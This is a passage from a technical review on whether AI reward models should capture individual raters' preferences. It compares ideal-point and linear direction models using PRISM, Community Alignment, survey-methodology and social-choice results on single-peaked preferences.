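There is no sign that adapting to a new rater helps, but the differences are too small, given their spread, to show that it does harm. For people who took no part in training, the shared weights again beat the base reward model by about three points.

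A null result could also mean that the method cannot detect real individual preferences. To check, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial raters, each liking some qualities and disliking others, and had them judge the same pool of responses. For 37% of the response pairs, at least two raters had opposite preferences. A single direction for all raters predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each rater's own direction predicted 91%, so the method can recover strong individual differences.

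They also planted a preference in the PRISM data by removing any existing preference along one direction of the embedding and giving two groups of raters opposite preferences along it. With 15 comparisons per rater, held-out accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so PRISM has enough data per rater to reveal a preference of this kind.

But the planted preference was very strong. If the difference between two responses were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its component along any one direction would be about 1/64 of its length. The weakest signal that Eldagla and colleagues planted was half the length of a typical difference, or 32 times as large. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, but a method that detects such a signal could still miss an ordinary difference in taste. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their controls do not rule out preferences that are weaker or encoded differently.

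Their replication of LoRe also affects how to interpret the favourable results for weighted sums. They could not reproduce its published accuracies, and in private correspondence the LoRe team attributed the discrepancy to a bug in the released preprocessing code. The code wrote each chosen response as ordinary text and each rejected response as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation.

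After the correction, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, level with the base reward model. Bose and colleagues had published a lower figure, 71% for new raters on PRISM, so the bug's exact effect on their result is unclear. But the ten-point lead over a shared model is no longer good evidence for individual weights. On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe overfitted, predicting 99.5% of its training comparisons but only 61% of the held-out ones.

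### What follows for ideal points

Eldagla and colleagues tested weighted sums, not ideal points, but their result also counts against ideal points in the same embedding. This is an inference from the algebra, not an experimental finding. If all raters share one matrix $M$ for measuring distance, an ideal point model is a weighted sum plus a quality term, $-x_j^{\top}Mx_j$. On the earlier line of answers, where 100 words is at position 1 and 400 words is at position 3, a rater with ideal point $a$ gives the longer answer a lead of $4a-8$. The lead is −1.6 for the rater at 1.6 and 1.2 for the rater at 2.3. The −8 is the same for both raters, and a weighted sum can represent the $4a$ exactly.

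Ideal-point models therefore describe differences between raters with the same kind of term that failed to improve predictions on PRISM and Community Alignment. They could still predict better than a linear model because of the quality term, but that would be evidence for a better shared ranking rather than for a map of raters.

The inference is limited because Reward Basis Decomposition has no quadratic term. If a real one exists, omitting it adds error to every prediction, which could hide a small rater-specific term. The inference also assumes that raters share $M$. If they weigh features differently, as the people who compared colours in the study by Canal and colleagues apparently did, the individual part is quadratic too. PAL-A with a neural network is another exception, because it can transform the embedding nonlinearly before computing distances.

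The choice of embedding is a bigger concern. Skywork is a reward model trained to give each response a single score, so its embedding may have lost features of responses that raters disagree about. Barreto and colleagues found something similar when they adapted the last layer of an ordinary reward model to individual raters and saw no improvement. The planted preferences do not rule out such a loss, because Eldagla and colleagues defined them as directions in the Skywork embedding, which guaranteed that the method could represent them. The obvious next step is to repeat the test with an embedding trained on rater identities.

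### Do the data hide disagreement?

A defender of rater-specific terms can also blame the data. Chen and colleagues do this, objecting to strict rubrics and performance monitoring, and adding that a small fraction of raters supplies a disproportionate share of the data. In Pick-a-Pic, only 468 of 4,223 people appear in both the training and test data, and only 234 of those made more than 50 choices.

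The rubric may have produced the high agreement among Pick-a-Pic's raters, or some images may be better than others. A dataset collected under one rubric can't distinguish between these explanations.

PRISM is a harder case for this defence because its organisers wanted disagreement. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and gave them no guidelines about what makes a response good. They asked each participant to hold six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial in their community. Participants wrote their own prompts, and up to four models responded to each opening prompt. Participants rated each response by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing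 it to them.

Before these conversations, participants rated how important various qualities are in a language model. They largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness are important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Value alignment averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Participants' stated preferences therefore differed, but mainly on the more subjective qualities.

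PRISM's choices are less suited to revealing those differences. Since participants wrote their own prompts, two people rarely judged the same responses. After the opening turn, both responses came from the model the participant had rated highest, so they were more alike and their scores were closer together. The organisers also told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer so that length wouldn't influence the ratings. This removes most of the variation that could reveal a preference for long or short answers. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds noise because it is more demanding than a simple choice.

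*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Community Alignment, raises another objection to PRISM. It argues that raters cannot reveal a preference for something that no response offers. If someone who has lost a relative would like a religious message of comfort, and every response is secular, no one can infer that wish from their choice.

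To find out how often this happens, they surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, with four responses to each. For most prompts, two responses expressed opposite values (such as traditional and secular), a third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. Participants within each country varied widely in the values they chose. Yet when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model generated four responses in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time.

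The remedy was to ask one model for four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single prompt. This raised coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60%. Four standard training methods could also steer a model towards any of the values tested much more easily with these responses, even compared with PRISM's responses from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues then used this method to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries. Many raters took part in many conversations, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses.

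If similar responses were the main obstacle, rater-specific terms should have helped on Community Alignment, which has varied responses and many comparisons per rater. They did not, so this explanation is much less convincing there than for PRISM. It is still possible, because Eldagla and colleagues used only English comparisons, which removes much of the variation between countries. Their 200 raters may have disagreed less than the full set would.

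The survey is also weaker evidence of stable individual tastes than it looks. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice of a value-laden response as 0 or 1 and each choice of a balanced response as 0.5, then averaged each person's scores. If the two main dimensions of values had equal shares of the prompts, each participant saw about seven prompts per dimension. If participants chose at random among the three written responses, their averages would center on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Some would therefore score well above or below 0.5 without having any preference.

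### Choices without a stable preference

Sixty years of survey research give reason to take random choice seriously. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI training may not reflect genuine preferences, describes a 1964 study in which people answered the same political questions at different times. On several issues, their later answers were only weakly related to their earlier ones. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Other people form a preference on the spot, so the wording or order of the options can change it.

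The authors expect people to have stable preferences when one AI response is clearly better, and less stable ones on questions of value or appropriateness. This is a problem for personalisation, because the subjective questions on which raters differ most are also the ones on which a rater is most likely to change their answer. PRISM partly fits this pattern, since its participants' reasons for choosing particular responses were only weakly related to the preferences they had stated in the survey.

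Instability also limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose a rater chooses a certain response 75% of the time whenever the same pair comes up. Even a perfect model of this rater would be right only 75% of the time, and the rater's choices on two occasions would match only 62.5% of the time. The 67% accuracy on Community Alignment could be close to the limit or far below it. If it is close, rater-specific terms have little left to explain. Asking raters to judge the same pairs again, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, would show how close it is.

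But unstable choices do not automatically favour a shared ranking. In tests on PRISM and on PluriHarms, a second dataset of human judgements, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If errors lean one way, the shared score stays biased even when it averages over more raters.

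Some apparent disagreement between raters comes from ambiguous wording in the question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. In this case, Ghafouri and colleagues would clarify the instructions rather than personalise the model. The source of the disagreement matters less if the only goal is prediction. A rater who always reads "helpful" the same way chooses consistently, so a rater-specific term could capture the effect.

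### Counting the dimensions of disagreement

If raters do differ, a spatial model needs to know in how many ways. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, report a measurement that seems to answer this. Three people rated each of 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The researchers put the ratings in a table with one row per answer and one column per rater, subtracted each column's mean, and computed

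$$d_R=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2},$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the squared singular values of the table, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent pattern of ratings. If the raters agree perfectly, there is one pattern and $d_R$ is 1. If their ratings are unrelated and equally spread out, $d_R$ equals the number of raters, which is its maximum.

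The result was about 2.1 for task quality, which raters could check against the question's requirements, and about 2.4 for two more subjective criteria. The measure cannot exceed 3 with three raters, so these figures do not mean that human taste has only two or three dimensions. Mukherjee and colleagues note this limit and add that the measure also reflects how much raters agree.

The entanglement is nearly complete. If $R$ raters spread their ratings equally and every pair of raters has the same correlation $r$, the formula reduces to

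$$d_R=\frac{R}{1+(R-1)r^2}.$$

The average correlation between raters was 0.474 for task quality, which implies a dimension of 2.07. For the subjective criteria, it was 0.357 and 0.364, which imply dimensions of 2.39 and 2.37. The reported dimensions almost exactly match these values, which come from the correlations alone. Raters who shared one ranking would produce the same numbers if they made independent mistakes large enough to lower the correlations to these levels.

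Adding raters raises the cap but does not solve this problem. At a correlation of 0.357, ten raters would give a value of 4.7 even if they differed only in their mistakes. The 2,582 sets in Community Alignment with at least ten raters each would allow a better measurement, but only if some of those raters judged the same set twice. Analysts could then subtract each person's inconsistency before counting the differences between people.

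## Do raters prefer a middle amount?

Ideal-point and direction models make nearly the same predictions for a rater who always wants more of a quality. Their predictions differ when a rater prefers a middle amount, so that the score rises to a peak and then falls as the amount increases.

Whether raters prefer a middle amount is a separate question from whether their preferences differ. If everybody wanted about 200 words, each rater would prefer a middle amount, and one shared ranking would still predict their choices well. The weak results for rater-specific terms on PRISM and Community Alignment therefore don't count against a preference for a middle amount.

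### Three versions of one answer

The most direct evidence would be a rater preferring a medium-length version of an answer to both a short and a long version of it. A single such result could be a mistake. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the medium answer's leads over the short and long ones, respectively, in this rater's scores. If the rater makes the two comparisons independently, the medium answer wins both with probability $\sigma(d_1)\,\sigma(d_2)$.

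If a rater's preference only rises or only falls with length, the medium answer has no lead over one of the other two, so it wins that comparison at most half the time. A rater who prefers the medium answer to each of the others more than half the time must therefore have a preference that peaks at a middle length.

The three lengths need to be far apart. On the earlier line of answers, the rater with an ideal point at 1.6 prefers 200 words to both 100 and 400 only 47% of the time, but to both 50 and 800 about 91% of the time. With ten sets of 50, 200 and 800 words, this rater would have about an 80% chance of preferring the medium answer to both others in at least nine sets. A rater without a peak would have at most a 1% chance. Twenty comparisons per person could therefore reveal many individual peaks, provided that only the length changes. But longer answers usually also contain more information,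 and perhaps more errors.

Group averages are not enough. In this invented example, two people rate the three versions out of ten.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Rater B | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 5.5 | 8 | 5.5 |

The average has a clear peak at the medium length, even though rater A always prefers the longer answer and rater B always prefers the shorter one. The average can also be nearly flat when every rater has a peak, if those peaks are spread evenly over the range of lengths. An experiment that varies length, warmth or hedging over three or more levels can therefore provide evidence for ideal points only if it reports individual raters' curves.

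### Curvature in the quality term

Most collections of AI preference data contain no such sets of three, but an analyst can look for a bend in a fitted model. Take the earlier sum of a quality term and a direction, now with $x$ as a response's position on one quality and $q$ free to have any shape:

$$u_i(x)=q(x)+w_i x .$$

An ideal point model is the case $q(x)=-x^2$ with $w_i=2a_i$. It may seem that the analyst only has to plot the fitted $q$ and see whether it has a peak. But for any number $c$,

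$$q(x)+w_i x=\big(q(x)+cx\big)+(w_i-c)\,x ,$$

so adding a slope to the quality term and subtracting it from every rater's weight leaves all predictions unchanged. The table shows two quality terms that fit the earlier line of answers equally well.

| Answer | Position | $-x^2$ | $-x^2+4x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 words | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 200 words | 2 | −4 | 4 |
| 400 words | 3 | −9 | 3 |
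| 800 words | 4 | −16 | 0 |

The raters at 1.6 and 2.3 have weights of 3.2 and 4.6 with the first quality term, and −0.8 and 0.6 with the second. Their scores are the same either way. The first term makes shorter answers look better, and the second makes 200 words look best. Neither is a finding, because the quality term's slope depends on how the analyst chose to centre the weights.

The curvature does not depend on that choice. In both versions, the change at each step is 2 less than the change before it. Adding $cx$ does not change the second derivative $q''(x)$, and because $w_i x$ is a straight line, $q''(x)$ is also the curvature of every rater's score. If it is negative, every rater's score bends downward. With several features, $c$ becomes a list of numbers, and the data identify the matrix of second derivatives.

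Sets of three responses measure the same quantity. The chance that the middle response wins both comparisons, divided by the chance that it loses both, is $e^{d_1+d_2}$. When the responses are evenly spaced by a step of $h$,

$$d_1+d_2=2q(x)-q(x-h)-q(x+h),$$

from which the rater's weight has cancelled. For neighbouring answers on the line, the ratio is $e^2$, or about 7.4, for every rater, including one who wants 6,000 words.

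Curvature alone doesn't establish a peak. The score of a rater who wants 6,000 words bends downward but is still rising at 800 words. A rater's score peaks within the range of the responses only if $q'(x)+w_i$ changes from positive to negative there, which depends on the rater's weight as well as the curvature.

Curvature also depends on the scale. A line that is straight when length is measured in doublings is curved when length is measured in words, although changing the scale can never turn a rater who always wants more into one who wants a middle amount. Disagreement between raters helps to determine the scale. The difference between the scores of raters $i$ and $k$ is $(w_i-w_k)x$ plus a constant, so fitting the model selects the scale on which these differences are straight lines. If the rater-specific terms are too weak to estimate, as they were in the tests by Eldagla and colleagues,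 the data provide little evidence about the right scale, and a bend is hard to interpret.

Even a well-measured bend can have a cause other than a preference for the middle. If politically extreme responses contain more errors, the quality term will fall towards both ends even if nobody prefers moderation for its own sake. In the Community Notes model, for instance, notes with extreme factors could have low intercepts because they are less accurate. The earlier example of completeness and reading effort also passes the test, because each additional word adds less completeness than the one before. An experimenter has to vary length and content independently to separate these explanations.

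### Rejection from both ends

Ratings offer another kind of evidence. If people want the response nearest their own position, people at opposite ends of an axis should both reject a response in the middle.

Comparisons between two responses cannot show raters at both ends rejecting the same response. The square of the rater's position $a$ cancels, so the chance of preferring one response to the other only rises or only falls as $a$ increases. For example, given a choice between 50 and 200 words, raters who want 800 words choose 200, as do raters who want 200. Each comparison, taken alone, fits a direction model even if every rater has an ideal point. To see both ends reject a response, the experimenter has to ask raters whether they approve of it instead of whether they prefer it to another.

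Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, looked for this pattern in political data. Their example is a survey statement that current enforcement of US immigration law is fine. A conservative may disagree because they think enforcement is too weak, and a liberal because they think it is too harsh. They compared the generalized graded unfolding model, which allows agreement to peak partway along the axis, with standard models, in which agreement only rises or only falls.

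Researchers wrote ten statements about immigration, some moderate and some extreme, and collected 2,621 usable responses on a five-point scale. For two moderate statements, the standard model's curves were nearly flat, as if the answers contained no information about people's views, but the unfolding model showed disagreement on both sides. The unfolding model correctly predicted 45% of all answers, against 43% for the standard model. It identified 68% of the "strongly disagree" answers, against 54% for the standard model.

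For most purposes the two models gave similar results. The positions they assigned to people correlated at 0.94, and their correlations with people's self-described ideology were 0.627 and 0.618. The survey is good evidence that people at both ends reject some of the same statements, but allowing for this changed the overall map only slightly.

Dissenters in a 2015 US Supreme Court case recorded different reasons for the same vote. A centrist majority struck down a Maryland tax under a doctrine that limits states' power to burden interstate trade. Justices Scalia and Thomas dissented because they thought the doctrine does not exist. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Kagan, dissented because she thought the majority applied it too strictly. A standard model treats this case as almost unrelated to ideology. Across 203 divided decisions, the unfolding model fitted the votes somewhat better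 than two standard models, with a log-likelihood of −540 against −554 and −563 (closer to zero is better). For cases that split the court into left and right, the unfolding model produced ordinary one-sided curves.

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery also found a better fit for votes in the House of Representatives. This is more puzzling because a vote on a bill is formally a choice between the bill and the existing law, so members who choose the nearer option should divide into two sides. The proposed explanation is that members at the extremes reject bills that would move the law towards them because the bills are still too far from what they want. Such members have an ideal point but do not choose the nearer of two options. Raters of AI responses could behave the same way. Someone who wants 2,000 words might prefer an 800-word answer to a 200-word one and still mark both as bad.

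### One dimension that looks like two

Analysts who apply a direction model to people with ideal points may find more dimensions than there are. *Factor analysis*, a direction model common in psychology, explains the correlations between people's answers by a few hidden quantities, called factors, that each raise or lower an answer linearly. Van Schuur and Kiers (1994) warn in *Why Factor Analysis Often Is the Incorrect Model for Analyzing Bipolar Concepts* that it often yields an artificial extra factor when the data come from an unfolding model.

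The algebra shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose that rater $i$ gives response $j$ a rating of $-(x_j-a_i)^2$. Because factor analysis works with correlations, it removes each response's average rating, which leaves

$$2x_j\,(a_i-\bar a)-\big(a_i^2-\overline{a^2}\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over raters. The quality term $-x_j^2$ has gone, but two quantities that differ between raters remain, the position $a_i$ and its square. Take five raters at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and three responses.

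| Rater's position | Response at −1 | Response at 0 | Response at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| −1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | −6 | −2 | 2 |

Each entry is a rating minus its column's average. Ratings of the middle response are uncorrelated with the raters' positions, because the raters at −2 and 2 give it the same low rating. No linear function of $a_i$ can reproduce that column, so factor analysis needs a second factor. This factor measures how extreme a rater is, but it appears to be an independent trait because $a_i$ and $a_i^2$ are uncorrelated in this symmetric group. An analyst who found it in ratings of AI responses might call it strictness, because raters at both ends give low ratings to most responses.

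Comparisons avoid this mistake because $a_i^2$ cancels. But a direction model without a quality term still needs the extra feature to reproduce ideal-point preferences. The number of base functions that predicts best in a method such as PReF may therefore overstate the number of ways raters differ.

The reverse mistake is also possible, because an unfolding model could represent a real second dimension as rejection from both ends. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery tested this by simulating 100 people and 400 items from a two-dimensional model with no peaks. Their one-dimensional unfolding model recovered the first dimension almost perfectly, and the second dimension did not distort the result. But they accept that the model could fail if the second dimension were related to extremity on the first, for example if the most extreme legislators were less loyal to their party. The artificial factor has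 this same pattern, so votes alone may not show whether extreme people differ in some real trait or everyone's preferences have a peak.

### A dispute about questionnaires

Psychologists have argued over the same choice of model for personality and attitude questionnaires. Rensis Likert's method, now standard, adds up a person's agreement with a set of statements and assumes that more of a trait means more agreement. Louis Thurstone placed the statements along a scale and assumed that people endorse those closest to their own position. Drasgow, Chernyshenko and Stark (2010), in *75 Years After Likert*, sided with Thurstone and recommended ideal point models for measuring personality.

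Part of their case rests on earlier comparisons. In *Item Responding in Personality Assessment*, Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues fitted two ideal point models and two "more is better" models to answers on a standard personality questionnaire, and the ideal point models fitted as well or better. Their explanation is that ideal point models can produce a curve that only rises but don't have to. A more flexible model often fits at least as well just because it is more flexible, so the result supports using ideal point models but doesn't show that people's answers have peaks. Similarly, when Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated data without any peaks, the unfolding model fitted almost as well as the correct model, and the two sets of positions correlated at 0.999.

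Existing questionnaires are also poorly suited to finding peaks, because their builders usually drop statements that correlate weakly with the total score. As the middle column of the table shows, a moderate statement can have no correlation with people's positions because people at both ends reject it. Dropping such statements removes the ones most likely to reveal a peak, so finding that agreement with the rest only rises is weak evidence of how people respond in general.

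Chernyshenko, Stark and colleagues (2007), in *Constructing Personality Scales Under the Assumptions of an Ideal Point Response Process*, addressed this by building new scales on ideal point assumptions. They judged the approach more flexible and found no loss of validity, the degree to which scores measure what they should. This is a reasonable argument for the method, although it doesn't show that the new scales measure people better.

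The 2010 article drew published replies. Spector and Brannick (2010), in *If Thurstone Was Right, What Happens When We Factor Analyze Likert Scales?*, agreed that an unfolding model can better represent introspective judgements, such as ratings of one's own attitudes or personality. Drasgow, Chernyshenko and Stark (2010), in *Improving the Measurement of Psychological Variables*, answered that the choice of model matters for several practical tasks, including deciding how many dimensions a questionnaire measures.

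A person may reject "I am fairly talkative" because they talk more than that or less, and either way they are judging how well a description fits them. A person judging an AI model's explanation of a tax form is not describing themselves. The questionnaire evidence is restricted to introspective judgements, so it applies most naturally to AI responses that express an opinion, which raters can compare with their own.

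### Distance between opinions

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, studied such opinions on platforms where people discuss public issues. Participants write what they think and then vote on or rate other statements. The study's 11 datasets contain 1,462 participants, 3,958 statements and about 1.46 million triplets. Each triplet consists of a participant's own text, a statement the participant rated higher and one they rated lower. A model is correct on a triplet if it scores the higher-rated statement as closer to the participant's text.

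AI wrote few of the statements, at most 21 in all. These appear in three of the datasets, two on abortion and one on how chatbots should adapt to their users. People wrote all the statements in the other eight datasets, which come from the platforms Remesh and Polis.

Blair and colleagues assume an ideal point model, but they do not estimate ideal points from choices. They compute each one from the participant's own text. If $\psi(t)$ is the embedding of a text $t$, the utility of statement $x$ for a participant who wrote $a$ is

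$$u=-\lVert L^{\top}\psi(a)-L^{\top}\psi(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The matrix $L$ keeps the combinations of coordinates that matter for preferences and discards the rest, such as those that encode writing style. All participants in a dataset share $L$, so no participant has individual parameters.

Before learning $L$, they tested ordinary embeddings, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. They also made 875 hard triplets to test whether these embeddings capture opinions or only wording. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote a participant's text twice, once with the same opinion in different words and once with the opposite opinion in nearly the same words. In one example, a text says that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics, and the opposite version changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place".

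| Embedding model | Accuracy, real triplets | Accuracy, hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 8.2% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so BGE-large did much worse than guessing on the hard triplets. It nearly always placed the opposite opinion in similar words closer to the original. Blair and colleagues conclude that the success of these embeddings on real votes comes almost entirely from features such as wording that happen to accompany opinions. The evidence does not support so strong a claim. In a further set of rewrites made with the same prompt, the opposite opinions shared 70% of their words with the original on average, and the matching ones only 12%. A test with such a large difference in wording shows that wording can outweigh opinion, but not how much each contributes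 when people vote on statements that others wrote naturally.

The result is still a warning, because distance from an ideal point means little if an embedding places a claim next to its denial.

Training can correct part of the problem. Blair and colleagues prove that if wording on average favours the wrong statement in the training triplets, a model fits them better by giving wording less weight. They then fine-tuned sentence-T5-XL on 750 artificial triplets of this kind. Its accuracy rose from 48.3% to 80.0% on hard triplets and from 65.2% to 68.6% on real ones. Accuracy improved for 52% of the participants in the test data and fell for 31%.

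Learning $L$ from votes on the same topic worked better on real triplets, even with the original embedding. Accuracy stopped improving once $L$ kept 20 combinations of coordinates, and about 50 triplets per topic were enough to be more accurate than the adjusted embedding. Blair and colleagues compared four ways of scoring a statement, each fitted to the same votes, to test whether distance was the right form.

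| Scoring method | Accuracy, real triplets | Accuracy, hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after a linear map | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Distance after a nonlinear map | 73.5% | 66.5% |
| Distance, with separate maps for participants and statements | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Inner product after a linear map | 77.9% | 73.3% |

Comparing the first and last rows helps show whether people want a middle amount. The inner product is a direction model without a quality term, and the distance model adds the quality term $-\lVert L^{\top}\psi(x)\rVert^2$, which lowers the score of statements far from the origin. On real votes, the two methods were within 0.3 points of each other, less than the variation between repeated runs of the distance model. The votes therefore provide no evidence that people prefer a middle amount, at least with this embedding.

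Distance led by 7.8 points on the hard triplets, but these cannot show a peak either, because no participant voted on them and they contain no statement that goes too far in the direction a participant favours. The right answer paraphrases the participant's own text and the wrong answer contradicts it, so the test measures how well a method recognises the same opinion in other words.

Blair and colleagues suggest that the extra term may capture the quality of a statement, which an inner product ignores. Their own breakdown of the scores makes this doubtful for the hard triplets. In nine of the 11 datasets, the term on average favoured the wrong statement, and the inner product part of the score made up for it. The advantage may instead arise during fitting, because a model that includes the extra term learns a different $L$. (The breakdown comes from a single run, and averages can hide what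 happens in individual triplets.)

It is also unclear how much of the 77.6% depends on who is judging. All four methods take the participant into account, so the comparison doesn't include a single ranking shared by everyone. This matters most for the AI-written statements, where the distance model's accuracy was 88.3% and 85.5% on abortion and 76.7% on chatbots. One of the abortion surveys has only five statements, and the same five were used for fitting and testing, so a model could do well there by learning which statements are popular. On Remesh, however, there is direct evidence of differences between people. Blair and colleagues used the adjusted embedding to group participants by their own comments, and participants agreed with comments from their own group more often than with comments from other groups, by 6.7 percentage points on average.

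Two further analyses of these data would be more informative about peaks. The first would give both models the same free term for a statement's quality, then multiply the extra term by a number $\lambda$ and estimate $\lambda$ from the real votes. The second needs no embedding and would use the smaller abortion survey, in which 100 people each rated the same five AI-written statements from 0 to 6. If those statements can be ordered from most permissive to most restrictive, the ratings would show how many people rated a moderate statement above both a more permissive and a more restrictive one.

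## Can generated responses be ordered on one axis that fits every rater?

Raters can each prefer a middle amount of something without sharing an axis, so an analyst has to test for single-peakedness separately. The test requires only rankings, not an embedding or a fitted model. Both raters with ideal points and raters in a direction model can pass it.

### When a rater dislikes hedging

Suppose a user asks a language model whether their city should ban cars from its centre. Answer A argues for a ban, answer B lists considerations on both sides without reaching a conclusion, and answer C argues against a ban. Three raters rank the answers.

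| Rater | Ranking | View |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | Supports the ban |
| 2 | B, C, A | Unsure, leaning against |
| 3 | C, A, B | Opposes the ban, but would rather read a clear argument for it than a hedged answer |

No ordering of responses A, B and C on one axis fits all three raters. The order A, B, C fits raters 1 and 2, but rater 3 prefers both end responses to the middle one. The axis fails for rater 2 if A is in the middle, and for rater 1 if C is in the middle.

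If a rater's preference has a single peak along an axis, that rater never ranks the middle one of any three responses last. So if one axis fits every rater, every set of three responses includes at least one that no rater ranks last of the three. When there are only three responses in total, this *triple condition* also guarantees that such an axis exists, because the analyst can put the response that no rater ranks last in the middle.

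The same three rankings send the majority round in a circle. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. As Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) explain in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, this cannot happen when preferences are single-peaked. In a circle, some response beats the middle one, and the remaining response beats that response. Any two majorities have at least one rater in common, and that rater ranks the middle response last, which single-peakedness forbids. (What a developer should do about such a circle is a separate problem.)

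### When two moderate answers differ in quality

With four or more responses, the triple condition is not enough. For example, a fourth answer, D, recommends a ban if the centre has good public transport and advises against one otherwise. A supporter of the ban ranks the answers A, D, B, C, and an opponent ranks them C, D, B, A. They disagree about A and C, but both find D more useful than B.

Two raters can never violate the triple condition, because they can rank at most two of any three responses last. Yet no axis fits these two. A and C must be at the ends, since each is someone's last choice, which leaves two possible orders:

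- In the order A, D, B, C, the opponent prefers both C and D to B, which lies between them.
- In the order A, B, D, C, the supporter prefers both A and D to B, which again lies between them.

Ballester and Haeringer proved in 2011 that a set of rankings is single-peaked if and only if it satisfies the triple condition and avoids one pattern involving two raters and four responses $a,b,c,d$. In this pattern, one rater ranks $a$ above $b$ above $c$, the other ranks $c$ above $b$ above $a$, and both rank $d$ above $b$. Lackner and Lackner (2015) state this result in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*.

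AI responses could easily produce this pattern. Even if B and D approach the question the same way, the pattern can arise when one of these moderate answers is clearer or more accurate than the other and raters on both sides notice. If quality can vary freely from response to response, there may be no single ordering of the responses that fits every rater, even when the raters differ along only one dimension.

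What survives is an order of the raters. In the earlier sum of a quality term and a direction, with one dimension, rater $i$'s lead for response $j$ over response $k$ is

$$u_i(j)-u_i(k)=q_j-q_k+w_i(x_j-x_k).$$

As $w_i$ increases, this lead changes sign at most once. So if the raters are ordered by weight, the preference between any two responses switches at most once along the line. Social choice theorists call such preferences *single-crossing*. Single-crossing preferences also rule out majority cycles, so rater 3's dislike of hedging breaks this condition too. Differences in quality break only the ordering of responses, while a dislike of hedging unrelated to a rater's view of the ban breaks the orderings of both responses and raters.

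### Searching for an axis

An analyst can look for an axis by working inwards from the ends. Any response that some rater ranks last must be at an end, so if raters rank three or more different responses last, there is no axis. Otherwise the analyst places the last-ranked responses at the ends and repeats the process with the rest. A response cannot go next to one already in place if some rater ranks it below both that neighbour and another response not yet placed. If this rules out both sides for a response, the search fails.

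For the supporter and the opponent, A and C go to the ends of the axis first. Of the remaining two responses, both raters rank B lower. B cannot go next to A, because the supporter prefers both A and D to B, or next to C, because the opponent prefers both C and D to B.

Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk, in *Single-peaked consistency and its complexity*, gave an efficient algorithm for finding an axis. Elkind and colleagues present a simplified version that runs in linear time. The analyst needs neither algorithm for a small set of responses, because a computer can try every possible axis. There are 60 for five responses and about 1.8 million for ten.

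An exact test is too strict for real raters, who make mistakes. Suppose the earlier rater, whose ideal length is about 150 words, ranks the five answers by repeatedly choosing a favourite from those left. If the probabilities at each step follow the same scores as in the logistic formula, about 19% of the resulting rankings will not be single-peaked on the length axis. Ten such raters would all fit that axis only 12% of the time, even though each has an ideal point on it.

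A better measure is the largest share of raters whose rankings fit a single axis. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, call this *proximity to single-peakedness* and write it as $S$. In the car-ban example with three raters, $S$ is 2/3. Finding the axis that fits the most raters is harder than checking whether one fits them all. Sui and colleagues use branch and bound, a search that discards a group of candidate axes once none of them can beat the best found so far.

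Most AI preference data contain comparisons instead of full rankings, which limits what researchers can test. If each rater compares only one pair, the data can never violate single-peakedness, however many raters there are, because every axis allows a ranking in which the chosen response comes first. The same is true if each rater only names a favourite out of four responses. To violate the triple condition, three raters must each reject a different response in favour of each of the other two, which takes six comparisons on the same three responses.

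Single comparisons can still reveal a majority circle if the experimenter assigns raters to pairs at random. The majorities in the sample then estimate those in the population, and a clear circle would show that the population's preferences are not single-peaked, unless raters' errors caused it. The absence of a circle is weak evidence that preferences are single-peaked. If ten more raters ranked the car-ban answers A, B, C, the circle would disappear, but there would still be no axis that fits every rater.

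*Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* shows that a computer can efficiently check whether a given axis fits every rater, even if the rankings have gaps or ties. Finding an axis is also efficient when the rankings are complete except for ties, but it is computationally hard in some other incomplete cases.

### How often random rankings fit

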